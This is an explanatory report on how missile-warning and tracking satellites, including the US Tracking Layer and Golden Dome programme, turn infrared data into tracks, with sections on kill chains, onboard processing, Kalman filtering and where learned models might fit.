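# Onboard AI processing for missile tracking and time-sensitive targeting from space

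## Missile defence from space: basic terms and programmes

Military satellites have watched for missile launches for more than half a century. They carry infrared sensors, which detect heat, and for most of that time they sent their data to the ground for computers and crews to interpret. Newer satellites do part of this work themselves. Onboard processing means analysing data on the satellite that collected it, so that the satellite can send down a short message about a moving object instead of a stream of raw images. Its main benefit is to reduce latency, the delay between an event and the moment a person or machine can act on data about it. An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour and is easiest to see for a few minutes of that time.

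### One missile from launch to impact

The American Institute of Physics (AIP) divides the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) into three phases: a boost phase under rocket power, a midcourse phase in which the payload coasts through space, and a short terminal phase in which it re-enters the atmosphere.

The engines burn for roughly three to five minutes. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study of orbital interceptors by Stein, Lewis and Lair for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, puts the burn at 289 seconds for North Korea's Hwasong-15 and 186 seconds for Russia's Topol, which burns out sooner because it uses solid fuel. The exhaust plume is bright and easy to track. Another advantage of attacking during the burn, according to Lamb's *Boost-Phase Defense Against Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, is that disabling the missile early enough stops it from releasing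 its warheads or decoys. However, a hit on the booster may not destroy the warhead, which can continue along its arc and land short of the target, perhaps in an allied country. Stein and colleagues call this the shortfall problem.

The missile's bright signal ends when its engines stop. A small manoeuvring stage, the "bus", then releases the warheads and any decoys. Most missiles begin this release well under 100 seconds after burnout, according to a Defense Science Board review cited by Stein and colleagues. For about the next twenty minutes, the defender has to track a group of cool objects in a vacuum, where a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path. Telling them apart is called discrimination. This becomes easier in the terminal phase because air slows light decoys more than it slows a warhead, but by then only about a minute remains and the defending weapon has to be close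 to the target.

A hypersonic glide vehicle also launches on top of a rocket, so its launch is just as visible. It then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere. It differs from a ballistic missile in its path rather than its speed. According to USNI News' *Report to Congress Hypersonic Missile Defense* (2025), ballistic missiles also fly at Mach 5 or more, about a mile a second. A few good measurements of a coasting warhead are enough to predict where it will land, but a glider can turn, so the defender has to keep watching it. The defender tracks the heat of the vehicle's skin as it pushes through the air, and this heat is much fainter than a rocket plume.

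A cruise missile resembles a small pilotless aircraft. It flies inside the atmosphere under engine power all the way, often at low altitude, and an aeroplane, ship or submarine can launch it without a large booster. Satellites that look for rocket plumes are therefore poorly suited to finding it.

### The kill chain and time-sensitive targets

Armed forces call the sequence of steps in an attack on a target a kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) use these steps for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear too late for the ordinary planning cycle. Allied versions differ slightly. NATO (2016), for example, adds an "exploit" step before the assessment.

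For an ICBM, the chain starts when a sensor registers a hot spot and software rules out clutter, such as sunlight on a cloud or a forest fire (find). The system then locates where the object rose from and identifies it as a missile or a satellite launch (fix). Italy, in a comment on the NATO doctrine, places positive identification of a target in this step. The system next builds a track, a running estimate of the object's position and motion. In the target step, people or software pick a weapon that can reach the missile, and whoever holds engagement authority, the right to order a weapon to fire, decides whether to use it. The interceptor then flies (engage). Sensor data are then used to check whether the plume went out, whether the warhead survived, and whether there is time for another shot (assess).

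A time-sensitive target is one that requires a quick response because it is dangerous now or will soon be out of reach. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* singles out such targets for special consideration. A boosting ICBM meets both criteria, as does a truck that has launched a missile and is about to drive away and hide. Satellites that track missiles can help find the truck by showing where the missile came from.

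The delays along the chain add up. Onboard processing can shorten finding, fixing and tracking, but by itself it does not shorten the minute an officer may need to decide. Plans for faster satellites therefore tend to lead to arguments about who or what makes the decision.

### Warning, tracking and fire control

Descriptions of missile-defence satellites often run together three jobs that make quite different demands.

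Warning means reporting that a missile has been launched, from where, and roughly which way it is heading. A national leader or base commander can use that information even if the position is off by a few kilometres. Tracking means following the missile through its flight. Fire control means giving a weapon data good enough to steer by. This requires a more accurate track, updated more often and delivered sooner, so a satellite that is excellent for warning can still be useless for fire control.

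The Space Development Agency (SDA), the Pentagon office that is buying a large constellation of small satellites in low orbit, distinguishes missile defence from missile warning and tracking. Its Tracking Layer is to provide warning, tracking and identification worldwide. For missile defence, the SDA's *Tracking Layer* (2024) commits only to a plan to "demonstrate" it as well, using some sensors of fire-control quality. *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two kinds of satellite in the first operational batch. Missile-tracking satellites have a wide field of view and can detect a launch without cueing, which means being directed where to look by another source. Missile-defence satellites see a smaller area more accurately but depend on cueing.

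A single satellite measures only the direction to an object, so it produces a two-dimensional track. A three-dimensional track requires views of the same object from different angles. In the design that GAO describes, the satellites form two-dimensional tracks on board and a ground system fuses them into three-dimensional ones, so the most important step for aiming a weapon happens on Earth, at least in the early batches.

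### From high orbits to low ones

The first US warning satellites to serve for decades, those of the Defense Support Program, began launching in 1970. They sat in geosynchronous orbit, about 22,000 miles up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stares at the same region all the time. The Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) followed with more sensitive sensors, some of them on highly elliptical orbits that linger over the polar regions. These systems work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* credits the two generations with warning US and Israeli forces of Iran's missile attacks in April and October 2024. GAO lists the constellations, past and planned, as of January 2026:

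| Constellation | First launch | Orbit | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Support Program | 1970 | Geosynchronous | More than 20 |
| SBIRS | 2011 | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 10, including sensors on other satellites |
| Next Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared | Planned for 2026 | Geosynchronous and highly elliptical | 4 |
| Medium-orbit warning and tracking satellites | Planned for 2026 | Medium | 24–36 |
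| Tracking Layer and its communications satellites, first three operational batches | 2025 | Low | 616 |

The Pentagon turned to low orbit for two reasons. Gliders are dim and hard to follow from high orbit, and a handful of expensive satellites in fixed, predictable positions is an inviting target for China or Russia, both of which are developing ways to attack satellites. Several hundred cheap satellites in low orbit are closer to the objects they track, and losing one matters less.

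Low orbit also has drawbacks. A satellite in low orbit can observe a given patch of ground for only about ten minutes, so constant coverage requires many satellites that hand over tracked objects from one to the next. GAO also notes that the satellites' speed across the Earth makes it harder to separate a target from the background, and that each satellite lasts about five years. Onboard processing is appealing partly because a satellite that passes a ground station quickly has little time to send down raw images.

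The idea of tracking missiles from low orbit is older than the SDA. SBIRS was meant to include a low-orbit part, but the Pentagon handed that part to the Missile Defense Agency in 2001. According to Space Systems Command, it became the Space Tracking and Surveillance System, an experimental programme. The SDA, which the Pentagon set up in 2019, buys its satellites in batches called tranches. Tranche 0, a demonstration, began launching in April 2023, and Tranche 1 was meant to be the first of practical use to commanders. The agency plans to reach full capability with Tranche 3, which is due to start launching in 2029, though GAO doubts the schedule.

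Russia and China also have missile warning satellites. The Soviet Union began launching its Oko satellites in the 1970s, and since 2015 Russia has been replacing them with Tundra satellites, which follow highly elliptical orbits over the northern hemisphere. Independent analysts doubt that all the Tundra satellites still work. China acknowledges less about its satellites, but Western analysts believe that some in its TJS series, which officially tests communications technology from geosynchronous orbit, carry infrared warning sensors. In 2019 Vladimir Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile warning system. Neither government publishes audits like GAO's, and outsiders have very little information about the computing aboard these satellites.

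### What "AI" covers

Officials and companies apply the word to three sorts of software.

Classical signal processing follows rules that engineers wrote based on physics and statistics. It subtracts one image from the next to remove the still background, flags pixels brighter than a threshold, and joins the flagged points into a plausible path. Engineers used these methods long before the present interest in AI. According to GAO, the Tracking Layer's onboard processor detects potential targets in the image, forms a two-dimensional track, and converts it to a standard message, all of which classical processing could do.

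Developers train a learned model, such as a neural network, by showing it many images with and without missiles and adjusting its internal numbers until it sorts them well. Such a model may detect faint patterns that nobody thought to write a rule for. It may also fail on clouds, sensors or missiles unlike those in its training data, and real recordings of hostile launches are scarce.

Optimisation software chooses among options, and in missile defence it typically assigns weapons to targets. Suppose two missiles threaten equally valuable cities and the defender has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of a hit. Firing both at one missile lets an expected 1.09 missiles through (0.3 × 0.3 + 1), while firing one at each lets through 0.6 (0.3 + 0.3). With hundreds of interceptors, all moving, and targets of uncertain identity, no human staff can do this calculation in time. But the quality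 of the software's assignments depends on how accurate the hit probabilities and values that people give it are.

Much of what vendors sell as AI is signal processing or optimisation. Space Systems Command's *Space Force's Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* says that interceptors and tracking satellites "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" but doesn't specify any software. Statements about learned models are sometimes more concrete, but they tend to concern the future. Erwin, a reporter at SpaceNews, quotes a Lockheed Martin vice-president as saying that the company was developing machine-learning algorithms for the next geosynchronous warning satellites and could move them to its SDA satellites to track dim targets. This is evidence that the company intends to use learned models and that the hardware accepts new software in orbit, but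 not that a learned model is finding missiles today.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control people have over an automated weapon. With a person in the loop, the system cannot fire until someone approves that particular engagement. With a person on the loop, the system engages targets on its own while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

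The last definition depends on the time available to intervene, not on the equipment. An officer whose console has a stop button is on the loop with two minutes to use it, but only nominally with four seconds. The same system can therefore move from one category to another when the missile is faster or the warning comes later.

Pre-delegation means granting engagement authority in advance, under stated conditions, to a lower commander or to a machine. In *Golden Dome One Year In* (2026), a panel discussion at the Washington think tank CSIS, retired general Daniel Karbler, former head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued for pushing authority down to the lowest possible level because some threats appear with no useful notice. He was speaking of commanders, with a recent drone or balloon incident over El Paso in mind. Whether the lowest level could be software is a separate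 question, and the law and policy on it are more complicated than "lowest possible level" suggests.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Golden Dome, the programme that now drives most American work on these satellites, began with an executive order on 27 January 2025. It is meant to defend the US homeland against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, and the order called for interceptors in orbit that can strike missiles during boost. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist on the CSIS panel, stressed that it is an initiative to connect existing systems and add new ones, not a single machine. It starts from a modest base of 44 ground-based interceptors in Alaska and California, meant to stop a few North Korean missiles. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to the American Physical Society, judges that the interceptor system has yet to show reliable defence against a realistic threat.

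The Air Force had a scheme for weapons in orbit, called BAMBI, in 1961. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative produced Brilliant Pebbles in the late 1980s, which Stein and colleagues regard as roughly the present plan, 35 years earlier. Each Pebble was an interceptor inside a "life jacket", a small satellite with its own sensor, so that it could detect a launch without being cued by a second constellation. The designers meant to put nearly the whole kill chain on board. The Clinton administration ended the project after taking office in 1993. Launch has since become far cheaper, which removes one of the old objections.

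The current version spreads the work over several programmes. It relies on the warning and tracking satellites described above for sensing, and adds satellites to track aircraft. Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program* announced a $4.16 billion agreement with SpaceX for a first constellation by 2028, whose design includes "resilient ground processing". According to DefenseScoop (2026), these satellites are also meant to track drones and cruise missiles, which would fill the gap left by plume-watching satellites.

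In late 2025 and early 2026, the Space Force made 20 agreements with 12 companies to work on space-based interceptors, worth up to $3.2 billion in total. The Space Systems Command announcement names eleven of the companies; the list in Via Satellite's *Space Force Awards $3.2 Billion to 12 Companies for Space-Based Interceptor Work* (2026) also includes SpaceX. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) describes the four gates at which the companies compete for prizes: a design with tested components, a prototype, a demonstration in space, and integration with the rest of the system. The companies had finished the first gate by August. The Pentagon will decide on production only after all four gates.

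Marcia Holmes, the programme's deputy director, said in November that the command software meant to link sensors to weapons had passed several tests "with flying colors". DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) adds that few details of the tests are available. The programme also ran a major test at White Sands, New Mexico, in June, which Albon reports the Pentagon's independent testing office did not oversee. Holmes's claim is weak evidence because her office is building the system and has not published the criteria for passing. The official aim is a first operational capability by the summer of 2028 and completion in 2035.

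The cost of Golden Dome depends on what the system includes. President Trump gave a figure of $175 billion in May 2025, and General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has since raised it to $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system meeting the executive order's requirements would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO had to assume a design because the Pentagon has not released its own. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that the CBO thinks the official figure covers a shorter period and perhaps a smaller system, or leaves out money from other military accounts.

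Orbital interceptors make up about 60% of the larger figure because interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so most are out of reach when a missile is launched. To have 20 within reach, enough for two shots at each of ten ICBMs, CBO assumes 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for each one within reach. Each lasts about five years, so maintaining that number for two decades would take some 30,000. *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles, 2026) quotes the analyst Todd Harrison, who estimates that about 1,900 would keep an average of two within reach of any single missile. Stein and colleagues estimate from several thousand to tens of thousands, depending mainly on how fast the enemy's missiles burn. These estimates conflict less than they seem to because they describe different attacks. Neither CBO's constellation nor any of the smaller ones would stop a full Russian salvo.

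Funding is the more immediate problem. Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in 2025 through reconciliation, a procedure that bypasses the ordinary spending bills. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested another $17.1 billion through a second reconciliation bill, which stalled, and only $398 million in its regular budget. Breaking Defense's *If funding falters, 'there's no Golden Dome,' Guetlein warns* (2026) reports that Guetlein warned in August that without a solution "there's no Golden Dome". In November Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget, which would leave the programme with a little over half of its request, and demanded an independent cost estimate. Holmes said that same week that the office was not worried because it had already committed all of its 2026 money to contracts. The White House was nevertheless asking Congress to allow $5 billion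 more under the stopgap budget, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026).

### What is secret

Some key details are classified: how faint an object the sensors can detect, how often the software raises a false alarm, how many seconds a track takes to reach a weapon, and under what conditions a commander may let the system act. The secrecy around Golden Dome has been unusually broad. In 2025 the Pentagon forbade officials to talk about it at all (Novelly, 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). The Space Force said at the end of its interceptor announcement that it would release no further information, for security reasons.

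Other questions cannot yet be answered, even by people with security clearances. For example, no one has fired a Golden Dome interceptor from orbit at a boosting missile.

The public evidence is therefore fragmentary, and each source should be used only for the conclusions it can support. Auditors with access to contracts and test plans can report that a satellite is late or a component immature, but they do not publish detection rates. Analysts can calculate how long a defender has from a missile's burn time and the height of an orbit, but not how well the defender will use that time. Researchers test detection models on simulated images or images taken from other sources. Investigators have examined in detail the failures of older automated defences, whose operators used different machines but faced some of the same pressures.

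## How satellites turn sensor data into tracks

The software on today's American tracking satellites is secret, but engineers published the design of a predecessor. The Midcourse Space Experiment (MSX), a missile-defence research satellite launched in 1996, carried a processor meant to find and follow up to 100 objects in infrared data without help from the ground. The processor weighed 18 kg and ran on 28 watts. *Technology Demonstration by the Onboard Signal and Data Processor* (Pfeiffer and Masson, 1996) describes each of its algorithms. Pfeiffer, Tsai and colleagues then patented a more ambitious version for a missile tracker in low orbit, under the title *Background adaptive target detection and tracking with multiple observation and processing stages*.

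In GAO's outline, the Tracking Layer's processor makes a detection, forms a track, and then sends a message, in the same order as the older designs. Those designs are therefore a fair guide to what the current software has to do, but not to how well it performs.

### From raw image to possible target

An infrared sensor's focal plane array is a chip covered with detectors, each of which turns the heat falling on it into a number. Together the numbers make an image. Each detector on the MSX satellite covered an angle of about 90 microradians (millionths of a radian), or a square 180 m wide at a distance of 2,000 km. A missile is much smaller than that, so it appears as a dot that the optics blur over a few pixels, with no shape to recognise.

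Some dots appear because cosmic rays and protons strike the detectors and cause sudden spikes. The MSX processor rejects a reading if it jumps from the previous one by more than a set amount and also reverses the direction of the previous change. The second condition keeps the processor from rejecting real targets, because the leading edge of a very bright object also produces a jump, but the readings keep rising.

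Detectors also differ, so two of them looking at the same scene give different readings. The processor corrects each raw reading Z using X = C₀ + C₁Z + C₂Z², with constants measured separately for each detector. Controllers can upload new constants as the sensor ages in orbit.

Next comes the background. The processor keeps a running estimate B of what each detector normally sees and nudges it towards every new reading:

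B(new) = B(old) + (1 − K) × (Z − B(old))

It then subtracts this estimate and keeps the remainder. K, a number between 0 and 1, sets how long past readings influence the estimate. Suppose the edge of a cloud raises the reading by 100 units. With K at 0.5, the remainder falls below 10 within four readings, while with K at 0.9 it takes 22. A low K therefore removes clouds quickly, but it also absorbs some of the target's light into the background. In the patent, the software keeps adjusting K to make the remainder as small as possible, so K falls over broken cloud and rises over a smooth scene.

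Two more operations make a faint dot stand out. The MSX sensor sweeps across the scene, so several detectors pass over the same spot in turn, and the processor adds their readings. Adding four readings multiplies a target's signal by four but random noise only by two. A matched filter then slides a template of the expected blur across the data and gives a high value wherever the two are similar.

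Finally, the processor discards everything below a threshold. The threshold is a multiple of the local noise, so it is higher over sunlit cloud than over dark ocean, and the same missile may be detectable over the ocean but not over the cloud. In one of its modes, the MSX processor also adjusts the threshold to hold the number of false alarms at a chosen level. A low false-alarm rate is therefore partly a choice of setting, and raising the threshold to get it means missing more targets. A vendor's figure for either false alarms or missed targets is of little use without the other.

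### Why one frame is never enough

Suppose a sensor has 4 million pixels, the software reads them once a second, and noise has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing any given pixel over the threshold. Noise alone would then produce an average of 4 false detections per frame, or 345,600 a day.

The software can filter out most false detections by checking whether each one reappears in the next frame. If a target can move at most two pixels between frames, it must reappear within a block of 5 × 5 pixels around its old position. Noise has about a 25-in-a-million chance of lighting up one of those 25 pixels, so the 4 false detections per frame lead to 0.0001 false pairs per frame, or about 9 a day. Two detections also give a speed and direction, which narrows the search in the third frame to perhaps 3 × 3 pixels. If the software requires a third detection there, noise produces one false track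 every 35 years.

Requiring detections in three consecutive frames delays a track by two seconds and misses some real targets. A sensor with a 90% chance of detecting a missile in any one frame has only a 73% chance of detecting it in three in a row. The MSX design relaxes the rule by giving a candidate two scans to reappear before dropping it.

Designers can also use the gain to detect dimmer targets. Suppose they lower the threshold so that noise exceeds it once in 10,000 readings instead of once in a million. If the noise follows a bell curve, the sensor can then detect targets about a fifth dimmer. Each frame now contains 400 false detections, and the three-frame rule produces 78 false tracks a day. Requiring a fourth detection cuts that to about one every two weeks. The patent's tracking sensor can find even objects too faint to stand out in any single frame. Its software adds up the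 light along each path a target could have taken through a burst of frames and applies a threshold only to the total.

All these calculations assume that false detections are independent of one another. That is roughly true of sensor noise, but a sunlit cloud edge crosses the threshold in frame after frame, in nearly the same place, so it easily passes a persistence test.

### Clutter from a moving satellite

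A satellite in geosynchronous orbit views a scene that barely moves, so subtracting one image from the next removes most of the Earth background. But a satellite 1,000 km up passes over more than 6 km of ground every second, so its software has to line up successive images before subtracting them. Any misalignment leaves a bright residue along every edge. If the brightness jumps by 1,000 units at the edge of a cloud, an error of a tenth of a pixel leaves about 100 units behind, which may be more than a dim target gives off.

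A single shift cannot align the whole of one image with the next, because clouds are higher than the ground. From a satellite moving at over 7 km a second, a stationary cloud top 10 km high appears to move across the ground at about 70 m a second, as fast as a light aircraft. The satellite's vibration adds further errors.

MSX largely avoided this difficulty because its processor only had to observe objects above the horizon, against cold space. The patented design has to look down, so it tracks clutter as well as targets. The software calculates how a point fixed to the Earth at a given altitude would move between scans, and adds detections that move that way to a list of known clutter. It keeps tracking them so that it can recognise them in later scans. A rocket that has just left its pad hardly moves at first and could be mistaken for clutter, so the software also checks whether supposedly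 fixed points change in brightness over several scans. It sets separate thresholds for different parts of the view according to the angle of the sun, which determines where reflections are worst.

Pfeiffer and colleagues claim in their patent that their process cuts false reports to the ground more than tenfold compared with earlier processes. The patent's performance curves come from simulated scenes, so they show that motion tests are useful but not what false-report rate a satellite would achieve over real weather.

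Defence officials told GAO that detecting targets in heavy clutter is the most uncertain aspect of the Tracking Layer, because each contractor has to show that its sensor and its own clutter-suppression algorithm work together in orbit. The SDA replies that its Tranche 0 contractors have demonstrated clutter suppression from low orbit several times, on a range of targets.

### Linking the dots

Once the software has a set of credible detections, it must match those in each frame to those in the previous one. With 100 detections in each of two frames, there are 10,000 possible pairs. The MSX processor pairs unmatched detections from successive scans, works out the velocity each pair implies, and compares it with a list of plausible velocities. At first, the list contains only zero, for stars, and the velocity of any object that the satellite has orders to follow. When a candidate track has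 matched three observations, the processor adds its velocity to the list, which speeds up the search for its companions. This suits missile defence because the objects released by one missile travel together at almost the same speed.

Objects too close together for the sensor to distinguish appear as a single clump. The processor tracks the centre of the clump, and when the clump breaks up, the processor uses the clump's velocity to start a track on each piece.

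Other designs wait for later images before deciding which detections belong to the same object. The algorithm in *Autonomous Angles-Only Multitarget Tracking for Spacecraft Swarms* (Kruger and D'Amico, 2020) keeps several possible ways of linking detections into tracks until later images show which fits best. It was written for spacecraft that watch one another, but it works under similar constraints: one camera, infrequent images and little computing power. The number of possible tracks multiplies with each image, so the software has to discard some and may discard the correct one.

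### Predicting and correcting

A chain of dots is a noisy record of where an object has been. A Kalman filter turns it into a running estimate of where the object is and how fast it is moving. The filter repeats two steps with every measurement.

The filter first predicts the object's new position. An object at position x moving at velocity v should be at x + vΔt after a time Δt. The filter also increases its uncertainty, since the object's velocity may have changed in the meantime. Engineers call this added uncertainty process noise.

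Then it corrects. The sensor reports a position z, and the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + G × (z − prediction)

The gain G is P / (P + R), where P is the variance (the square of the typical error) of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the typical error is 300 m for the prediction and 100 m for the measurement, and the measured position is 200 m ahead of the predicted one. G is then 90,000 / 100,000, or 0.9, so the estimate moves forward by 0.9 × 200 m, or 180 m. Its typical error drops to about 95 m, slightly less than that of the measurement alone.

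A tracking filter's weak point is its assumption about how the target moves. *Energy efficient optical tracking for space quantum communication* (2026), which uses the simplest kind of filter to follow satellites from the ground, notes that assuming constant velocity loses accuracy when the target accelerates noticeably. For a coasting warhead, engineers can replace that assumption with the law of gravity, which predicts its motion almost exactly, but no such law exists for a glider designed to be unpredictable.

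A glider that begins a sideways turn at twice the acceleration of gravity is 10 m off its original straight path after one second, which is too little to detect if each measurement is uncertain by 100 m. The gap grows to 250 m after five seconds and 1 km after ten. A filter with little process noise treats the first signs of the turn as measurement error and lags behind. A filter with a lot of process noise responds faster, but it also follows random measurement errors, so its velocity estimate becomes poor. An interceptor needs a good velocity estimate because it has to fly to where the target will be.

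*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tests a tracking filter on a simulated SR-71, a very fast reconnaissance aircraft, entering a banked turn. With the best setting for process noise, the typical error in the filter's horizontal angle was 77 arcseconds. With a setting several thousand times lower, it was 778, above the study's limit of 720. Even the well-tuned filter took up to three seconds to recover from the start of the turn. The researchers could search for the best setting for a known turn, but a defender has to choose one before knowing what the enemy's vehicle will do. The alternative is to run several filters side by side with different assumptions and favour whichever fits best.

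### What the satellite sends down

In Tranche 1 of the Tracking Layer, the onboard work ends with a two-dimensional track. According to GAO, the track contains the missile's position, its motion through the field of view and its brightness. A standard message carries the track in OPGA-79, an existing format used so that systems that already receive missile warnings can read it, according to the Space Development Agency's fact sheet *Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture (PWSA) Tracking Layer*.

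If each of the 4 million pixels in the earlier example takes up two bytes, the raw images amount to 8 megabytes a second, whereas a track needs only a handful of numbers. Tranche 1 satellites are also meant to send raw data when the links have room. Engineers will need that data to find out what the software missed.

The wide field-of-view sensor in Tranche 1 images the whole visible disk of the Earth in short-wave infrared, where rocket plumes are bright but reflected sunlight also appears. The medium field-of-view sensor depends on cues. The system in the patent has a similar division, with a scanning sensor that searches for targets and a staring sensor that follows them. According to the inventors, the staring sensor would spend most of its time on false alarms without clutter suppression.

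The same arrangement gives the clearest case for processing on board. The staring sensor in the patent can look at a target more than once per second. Pfeiffer and colleagues argue that sending a report to the ground and waiting for a pointing command would take too long for this, and that nobody could schedule so many commands from the ground. Their two sensors are on one satellite, but Tranche 1 puts the wide and medium sensors on different satellites. A cue must therefore pass between satellites, and the delay depends on the communications links as well as the processor.

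### Why one view is not enough

By itself, a camera image gives the direction to a target but not its distance. If the directional error is 50 microradians and the target is 2,000 km away, the target's position across the line of sight is uncertain by about 100 m (0.00005 × 2,000,000 m).

A second satellite supplies another line, and the target lies where the two cross. The accuracy of the position depends on the angle between the lines. If both satellites are 2,000 km from the target and each has an error of 100 m, lines that cross at 90 degrees fix the position to about 100 m in every direction in their plane. The error in the worst direction is about 270 m at 30 degrees, 800 m at 10 degrees, and 1.6 km at 5 degrees. Two satellites that fly close together are therefore little better than one. Their time stamps also have to agree, because a missile moving at 6 km a second covers 100 m in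 17 milliseconds.

Methods for estimating distance from a single viewpoint rely on assumptions. The MSX processor attempts to calculate range from the curve of a long track, because an object coasting under gravity can follow only certain paths. Pfeiffer and Masson say the calculation's success depends on the viewing geometry. The patented system also compares tracks with stored profiles of how known missiles climb and accelerate. Neither method suits a manoeuvring glider.

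A Space Development Agency fact sheet grades the agency's plans by the quality of tracking data they would provide. Tranche 1 alone gives nearly global "mono" coverage (one satellite's view), which is good enough to point a radar in the right direction. Adding satellites in medium orbit gives nearly global stereo coverage and "initial targeting-quality data". Only Tranche 2 adds stereo tracks of fire-control quality. The fact sheet does not define these grades in metres or seconds. DefenseScoop reported that only 6 of the 54 Tranche 2 satellites would produce data accurate enough to plan an intercept. The share built for missile defence is growing, as half of the 36 additional satellites the agency ordered for Tranche 3 in July 2026 are missile-defence models.

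### Fusion on the ground, and plans to move it

According to GAO, each contractor's satellites send their two-dimensional tracks to that contractor's own ground system, which relays them to SUPERNOVA, a shared ground system that General Dynamics is building. SUPERNOVA passes each two-dimensional track on to military and intelligence users, and also combines tracks from different satellites into three-dimensional ones. A warning can therefore go out before a three-dimensional track exists, but using a weapon requires one.

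Fusion also requires matching each missile seen by one satellite to the same missile seen by another. If two satellites each see ten missiles, there are 100 possible pairings, and lines of sight that happen to pass close to each other create "ghosts", positions where there is nothing. Small errors in each satellite's estimate of where it is pointing make this worse. The ground is a sensible place for fusion because it has more computing power and can receive tracks from every satellite. The SDA added the fusion software to General Dynamics' contract late, in August 2024, about a year before the first Tranche 1 launch.

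Fusing sensor data in orbit would avoid sending it to the ground first and let satellites directly cue one another or, eventually, an interceptor. A 2023 briefing by the Space Development Agency (SDA) shows a progression from fusion on the ground, to fusion in orbit with help from the ground, to fusion in orbit, but it lists these steps under "custody", the job of keeping track of targets on the surface, and not under missile tracking. The agency's 2026 programme summary lists "multi-phenomenology, on-orbit fusion" as a demonstration for both Tranche 1 and Tranche 2. This means combining different kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared, which is a different problem from crossing two infrared lines of sight. Neither document commits the SDA to forming three-dimensional missile tracks aboard Tranche 2 satellites as a routine service.

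FOO Fighter is a set of eight satellites from the Boeing subsidiary Millennium Space Systems for demonstrating fire control. C4ISRNET's *Millennium wins FOO Fighter contract for SDA missile tracking* (2024) gave late 2026 as the planned launch date. The Space Development Agency's summary lists fire control and on-orbit fusion among the project's purposes, along with a dedicated ground system to support it.

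The Space Development Agency (SDA) calls the computers that would host such software the Battle Management Layer. The agency's *Proliferated Warfighter Space Architecture (PWSA) Battle Management Layer* describes a processing module on each Transport satellite. These communications satellites relay data for the Tracking Layer. Operators can upload new applications to the module, which the agency calls "massless payloads". The agency says the layer will support "time-sensitive kill chain closure", but the specific functions it lists for Tranche 1 are limited to managing the network, the missions and the data. In Tranche 2, the layer would also send requests to commercial and partner satellites to follow surface targets before those targets launch anything. The agency gives this as the reason the layer needs data fusion in Tranche 2.

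The fact sheet describes artificial intelligence as software that learns which data matter and decides what to send first. Derek Tournear, then the SDA's director, described it similarly in 2024. *AI Underpins the Pentagon's Space Ambitions*, an article by Ferster for the satellite-equipment company Kratos, quotes him as saying that Tranche 1 would rely on "manually intensive" processing on the ground to route data. He wanted the satellites to do this themselves from Tranche 2 onwards. Routing matters because even a perfect track is useless if it arrives late. It is also a much safer job for a learned model than deciding what is a missile, because a bad route delays the data and the network can try another.

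### Where learned models fit

Learned models could take over several parts of the sequence, most naturally the steps between the corrected image and the list of detections. A neural network trained on many examples of cloud edges and moving dots can combine background subtraction, matched filtering and thresholding in one pass, giving each pixel or small patch a score. It could pick up patterns that a fixed template misses, such as the way glint flickers. But someone still has to choose the score that counts as a detection, so the arithmetic of false alarms applies to a network just as it does to a brightness threshold. A network's errors are also likely to repeat from frame to frame when the scene stays similar, which makes requiring detections to persist across frames less effective at filtering out false alarms.

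A model could also learn to identify the type of missile from recorded launches, if there are enough of them. The patented design already does a simple version of this on board by comparing tracks with stored profiles. In linking, a model could score how likely dots are to belong together.

In filtering, AI usually assists the Kalman filter rather than replacing it, for instance by estimating how much process noise to allow at each moment. *Neural-Enhanced Micro-Kalman Filtering for Satellite Tracking* (2026) is a recent example. Its measurement model assumes random errors that average zero and are unrelated from one sample to the next. Residue from a cloud edge fits neither assumption, so success under those conditions wouldn't show how such a filter performs over weather. Like the original Kalman filter, the hybrid outputs an uncertainty estimate, which an operator or an interceptor can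 use.

Learned models are less useful in the remaining steps. Detector correction relies on calibration, a standard fixes the message format, and finding where two lines of sight cross is geometry. A model might help decide which lines to pair, since that is another matching problem.

Space on board is limited. Ferster quotes an executive at the terminal maker ALL.SPACE, who said in a discussion of military AI that models in the field would have to be very small or trained for very specific tasks. The Space Development Agency (SDA) has a small experiment on this, the Prototype On-Orbit Experimental Testbed, which flies on a commercial satellite. The SDA says the testbed's objectives include running target-recognition software on images from the satellite's camera, hosting other developers' fusion algorithms, and learning to work within the processor's limits on size, weight and power.

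### Ships, trucks and aircraft

The Tracking Layer uses infrared sensors to detect targets by their heat. Trucks, ships and cruising aircraft give off far less heat than rockets, and cloud can hide them from these sensors completely. Radar works through cloud and at night. It also measures distance directly, from the time an echo takes to return, so a single satellite can locate a target in three dimensions, though much less precisely across the beam than along it.

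The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of range, so an aircraft 1,000 km from a radar returns an echo more than 120 times weaker than the same aircraft at 300 km. To compensate for the greater distance, a satellite needs a larger antenna, more power or more time on each target.

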